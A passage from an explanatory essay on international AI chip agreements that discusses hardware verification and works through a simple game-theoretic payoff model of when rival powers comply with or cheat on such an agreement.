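This is 0.1% for a single chip, 63% for 1,000 chips and over 99% for 5,000. The test is therefore a good defence against a large secret cluster but almost none against theft of a finished model, for which one compromised chip may be enough, as Aarne and Petrie point out. Randomly choosing which customer gets which chips would help, because a spy who had tampered with a few could not be sure where they would end up.

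### When keeping the agreement pays

Hardware controls can delay a determined state, but a great power with its own chip industry could eventually make chips without them. An agreement will last only if the main powers think they gain more by staying in than by leaving. Aarne and Petrie use a two-player model to examine this, and find that an agreement based on the chips they propose could be stable given reasonable parameters. They consider both agreements that only verify how members use their chips and agreements in which the chips themselves enforce the rules.

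A smaller calculation, with invented numbers, shows what this kind of stability depends on. Suppose two powers each value a working agreement at 60. A power that cheats without being caught gets 100, and the one it overtakes gets 0. If either catches the other cheating, both begin an open race, which is worth only 20 to each because of the danger. If the chance of detection is 70%, a power that cheats on an honest partner can expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, which is less than the 60 it would get by keeping the agreement.

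| One power's choice | The other complies | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 60 | 14 |
| Cheat | 44 | 20 |

If the chance of detection is above 50%, each power does better by complying when it expects the other to comply, so the agreement is stable in that sense. But each does better by cheating when it expects the other to cheat, so the same numbers can also lead to a race. A power should comply only if it thinks the other is more than about 27% likely to do so. The agreement may therefore be harder to start than to maintain, and early inspections are valuable partly because they give each side a reason to expect the other to comply.

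The agreement is more fragile when one power has a lead in AI. If that power is far enough ahead to value an open race, its outside option, at 50, then cheating is worth 65 to it, and it will leave unless the chance of detection rises above 80%. The leader has the least to fear from a race, and its departure would do the most damage.

Chips that enforce rules make cheating easier to detect and also reduce the gain from it. Suppose they block half of all undetected attempts, and a blocked attempt leaves the agreement intact. The average value of undetected cheating then falls from 100 to 80, and a 33% chance of detection is enough to deter two equal powers from cheating.

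Aarne and Petrie's model is also very simple, as they acknowledge. The players' preferences are crude, each player has only two actions, and the outcomes are all-or-nothing. Real governments can cheat a little, by running a few unregistered chips and seeing whether anyone objects. They can also respond mildly, with a fine or an extra inspection, which ought to help. Because the model has only two players, it leaves out a third country that might sell chips to one of them and the companies that might push a government to leave.

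Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly report cheating in one year out of twenty, and every report starts a race. Then even if both powers never cheat, the agreement has only a 60% chance of surviving ten years. The members need a way to check an accusation and an agreed response short of leaving before either starts to race.
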